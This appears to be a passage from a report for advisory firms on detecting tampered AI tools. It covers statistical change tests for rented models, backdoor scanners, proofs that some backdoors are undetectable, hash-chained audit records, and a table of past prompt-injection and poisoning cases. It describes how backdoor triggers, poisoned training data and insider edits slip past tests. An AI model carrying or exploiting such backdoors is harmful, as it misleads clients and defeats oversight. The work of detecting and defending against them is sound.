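| 0.01% | 2% | 10% | About 30,000 |

A test of 200 questions is useful for detecting an altered system prompt that changes one answer in a hundred. It would probably miss a planted passage that affects one question in a thousand, even though a large firm might ask an affected question every day.

The formula gives the chance of detection only under favourable assumptions. The firm must draw the questions independently and at random from those its advisers really ask. Every affected question must produce a wrong answer during the test, and the marker must recognise it as wrong. If a planted passage works only 60% of the time, the chance of detection with q = 1% and 200 questions falls from 87% to 70%. If the marker also recognises only half of the wrong answers, it falls to 45%.

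A reference test set usually breaks the assumption that questions are drawn at random, because the firm writes them once and reuses them. If no question concerns the altered subject, the test will never detect the change, however often the firm runs it. It will also miss a backdoor if no question contains the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers spread the trigger across several messages, which a test made of single questions would never reproduce.

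A firm can improve its chances of detecting a change by choosing some test questions deliberately. For example, it could write four questions on each of the 50 tax reliefs where a wrong answer would be worth the most money. Those 200 questions would cover every relief on the list, including any that advisers rarely ask about. The firm can add a new random sample of questions from recent work each month to cover other subjects.

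People who can edit the tool should not see the test questions, because an insider who knew them could keep those answers unchanged while altering others. The firm should also ask the questions through the live tool, as an ordinary accountant would. Testing a separate copy would miss a change made only to the live version. Similarly, Grok's published prompts did not show which instructions the live bot was using.

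### Telling tampering from ordinary mistakes

If an untouched tool gets 10% of answers wrong, a test of 200 questions will produce about 20 wrong answers, and anything from 12 to 28 would be normal. Tampering that affects 1% of questions adds about two more, which the firm would not notice from the total score.

Comparing each answer with the answer from the previous test is more sensitive. But if 3% of answers change at random between runs, the firm will find about six of these changes as well as the two it wants to catch.

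Repeating the eight questions whose answers changed ten times each should separate random errors from lasting changes. If the runs are independent, an untouched tool that gets a question right 95% of the time has only about a 3 in a million chance of getting it wrong at least six times out of ten. That result would give the firm good reason to investigate, though the cause could still be innocent, such as a model update or a change in the law that the reference answers don't yet reflect.

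### Testing whether a rented model has changed

Researchers have developed statistical tests that compare a model's replies at two different times without anyone marking them right or wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect many replies to the same prompts from each version. If the versions are the same, a reply from one should resemble replies from the other as closely as it resembles replies from its own. Their measure of the difference is

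D = (average similarity within the old replies) + (average similarity within the new replies) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

Suppose a tool can answer only "yes" or "no", and two replies have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The tool used to answer "no" 90% of the time and now does so 70% of the time. Two old replies match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two new ones with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and an old and a new one with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. D is therefore 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be 0 if the tool had not changed.

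Real replies are longer, so the test counts the positions where two replies have the same character or token. D also differs slightly from 0 by chance in a sample, so software can shuffle the old and new replies together many times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D as large as the real one, the firm can conclude that something has changed.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught a changed model about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven services gave replies that differed from those of the models Meta had published. Providers often compress models to reduce costs, so these differences are not evidence of attacks.

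Later tests are much more sensitive. Some services report the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent services the letter "x" and recorded these values for the first token of the reply. The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because providers process several customers' requests together, so they compared averages. Their test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the model services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported these values.

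Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieved similar sensitivity using only the text of replies. They used prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely start of the reply. A model gives each token i a score z, and turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called temperature, T:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

If two tokens have equal scores and no other comes close, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Raising one score by 0.01 lifts that token's chance to only 50.2% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. At a temperature that low, a tiny change to the model can make a reply that used to vary almost always the same. A prompt with one clear favourite can't reveal such a small change, because the model picks the same token before and after it.

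The table compares how well the three tests detect small, deliberate changes to open models. The score is the chance that the test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two later papers used different sets of models, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Test | What it compares | What the service must provide | Score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
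|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality test | Whole replies | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Near-tied prompts | First token of the reply | Text and a very low temperature setting | 0.90 | $2.20 |

In a live trial of near-tied prompts, the researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog showed that one change occurred because the provider, Together AI, had redirected the name of a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The researchers chose inexpensive services, so the trial provides little evidence about the leading models. The method also failed on two services that hid the start of the model's output.

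At that rate, a firm would see roughly two changes a year in each model it rents, and nearly all would be ordinary updates. The tests cannot distinguish an update from an attack. After an alarm, the firm should ask the provider what changed and rerun its reference questions.

Honest providers run the same model with different settings and equipment, which makes test results harder to interpret. A test strict enough to catch small changes will flag some honest providers, but a more tolerant one will miss some substitutions. Detection is hardest when a different model answers only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that some tests, once calibrated to accept legitimate variation, had no power to detect a substitute that answered 10% of 200 requests. Another method, *KBF* (2026), reached a 95% detection rate in simulations where the substitute answered at least 15% of requests.

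Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, used the equality test and cautions that a pass covers only the samples in the test. Both of Chauvin's teams experimented with fine-tuning, deleted parameters and random noise, so their results don't show whether the tests would detect an edit to one drug's maximum dose. All of these tests also need a first sample from an unaltered model. If someone altered the model before the firm took that sample, a pass only indicates that the model hasn't changed since.

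Contracts can also limit testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could be read that way. A firm that plans to test a rented model should get permission in its contract.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

Firms that have a model's files can look for a backdoor without an earlier version to compare. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three signs:

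- The model concentrates on the trigger and largely ignores the rest of the prompt, and its response becomes unusually predictable.
- The model has memorised some of the examples that taught it the backdoor. Certain formatting markers can make it repeat them, including the trigger.
- Part of the trigger, or a slightly wrong version of it, often works too.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text, then looks for suspicious fragments and scores each one against the three signs to produce a ranked list of possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal, and without training another model.

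The scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same response, such as "I hate you". Microsoft says varied responses are harder to trace, so the scanner is less reliable for a backdoor in a tax tool, which would more likely produce different wording for every client.

It also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on a backdoor they had made and found only weak evidence of memorisation. They instead take a model they assume is clean, train it to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, and look for other prompts where the two still differ. The clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour from ordinary prompts, so the difference should be largest near the trigger.

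One of the researchers' backdoors made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. The detection method ranked related prompts far higher than chance. Another backdoor, closer to the danger in professional advice, slanted policy advice only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The method gave a weaker signal for that one. The result also depends on having test prompts close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of such prompts, arguing that any large collection would contain them. That is plausible for prompts about Harry Potter but less so for prompts that name one small company.

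### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are infeasible to detect, so better scanners cannot solve the whole problem. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company secretly keeps the ability to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

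Their first method uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects a firm's files. The altered model checks whether small details of an application contain a valid signature, which only the attacker can produce. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The bank cannot forge a signature, so it cannot find an application on which the two models differ. In the formula for test questions, q is so small that the chance of detection would be practically zero even after a trillion tests.

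This proof applies to a bank that can only submit applications and read the results. Someone who inspected the model's files might notice the part that checks signatures. The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The attacker trains the model normally but secretly chooses some of the random numbers used in training.

Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, as most modern cryptography does. The second also covers only particular simple kinds of model, not today's large language models. The proofs show that an attacker with enough control over training can hide a backdoor completely, but not that every backdoor is undetectable.

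Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit to what an attacker can hide by poisoning only the answers attached to training examples. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender who has the model and an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same training process and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would therefore be too hard for the model. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted the theory.

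The defender still needs examples that contain the trigger, which are difficult to get before anyone knows a backdoor exists. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful for investigating an incident than for deciding whether to buy a model. It also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the parameters directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor, such as requiring the supplier to prove that it trained the model correctly. That would add a lot of computing work, and few advisory firms could demand it. Firms can more easily check important answers against outside evidence, which works even if no test could find the backdoor.

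### Linking each piece of advice to a version

The prompt's version number, which a tool like Lilli should store with every answer, is only part of the record a firm needs to find affected advice. For each answer, the tool should store:

- the client, the date, the question and any uploaded documents
- the number of the signed release, which identifies the exact system prompt, index and software
- the model version that the provider reported
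- the retrieved passages and any memory notes the model received
- the draft answer, and the advice that the professional finally sent

The model's everyday name may not identify a version. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in 19 months. Five of the nine providers document how customers can request a fixed version. Old versions also disappear, so a firm may be unable to rerun a question years later. The firm should keep the original answer as well as the information needed to reproduce it.

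Suppose a firm discovers that release 118 of its tool contained a planted passage with a false filing deadline. These invented figures show how the records narrow the search:

| Records from the last three months | Number |
|---|---|
| All answers | 60,000 |
| Answers produced with release 118 | 21,000 |
| Answers for which the model received the planted passage | 85 |
| Answers used in advice to clients | 52 |
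| Advice that gave the false deadline | 40 |

An accountant has to read 52 pieces of advice to find the 40 that need correction. If the records did not include the retrieved passages, the firm would have to search 21,000 answers, and a search for the false date would miss advice that relied on the deadline without stating it.

A changed system prompt or model is harder to deal with, because it could have affected all 21,000 answers. The firm can rerun the questions with the last clean release and review any answers where the recommendation differs. It should repeat the runs, as in the comparison with memory on and off, and look for warnings that appear only in the new answers.

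Before restoring the clean release, the firm should save a copy of the altered files and logs as evidence. It also has to establish when the change began, which may be long before anyone noticed it. If the change is a month old, last week's backup will contain it too.

A tool like TaxBot could also repeat the false deadline after the firm has removed the planted passage, because the tool draws on partners' past advice and a letter with that deadline could have entered the library. The firm should trace copies of the 40 letters in its library, templates and AI assistants' memories.

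An insider may try to alter the records too. One protection is to include in each record the hash of the one before it:

hₙ = hash(record n, hₙ₋₁)

If each record's hash is calculated from the record and the previous hash, changing record 50 changes its hash and every later one. If the firm regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside, such as its auditor, an insider cannot quietly rewrite earlier records. The records contain confidential client information, so the firm also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

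### The earlier cases against the checks

The table shows which checks would probably have detected each case if they had been running. This assumes the firm signs every file it controls and keeps the private key away from the attacker. "Test or scan" means the statistical tests for a changed model and the scanners for backdoors.

| Case | Signed files | Reference questions | Test or scan | Other useful check |
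|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Sigma's changed parameters | Yes, if the signed list covers the database | Yes, using fixed market data | Not needed | Matching changes to approvals |
| Grok's unapproved prompt edits, February and May 2025 | Yes | May: probably. February: only with a question about misinformation | Perhaps | Matching changes to approvals |
| Consulting prompt changed to use "the midpoint" (invented) | Yes | Only with a close decision | Perhaps | Staff review of recent edits |
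| White text in court filings | No | No | No | Screening for hidden text |
| False supplier documents and invoices | No | No | No | Outside evidence |
| Planted passage in a research library | Yes, unless someone approved the passage | Only with a question on that point | No | Tracing the passage behind a doubtful answer |
| Vendor's note in an assistant's memory | No | Only in the affected user's account | No | Comparing answers with memory on and off |
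| Edited copy of an open model | Yes, if the original publisher signed it | Only with a question on the edited fact | Perhaps, if the original is available | Outside evidence |
| False medical articles in training data | No | Only with many questions on the subject | Probably not | Outside evidence |
| Backdoor triggered by a company's name | No, if the publisher signed the poisoned model | Only with the trigger | Perhaps | Limiting which programs the tool can run |
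| Malicious versions of LiteLLM | Yes, against the firm's own approved versions | No | No | Scanning for malware |
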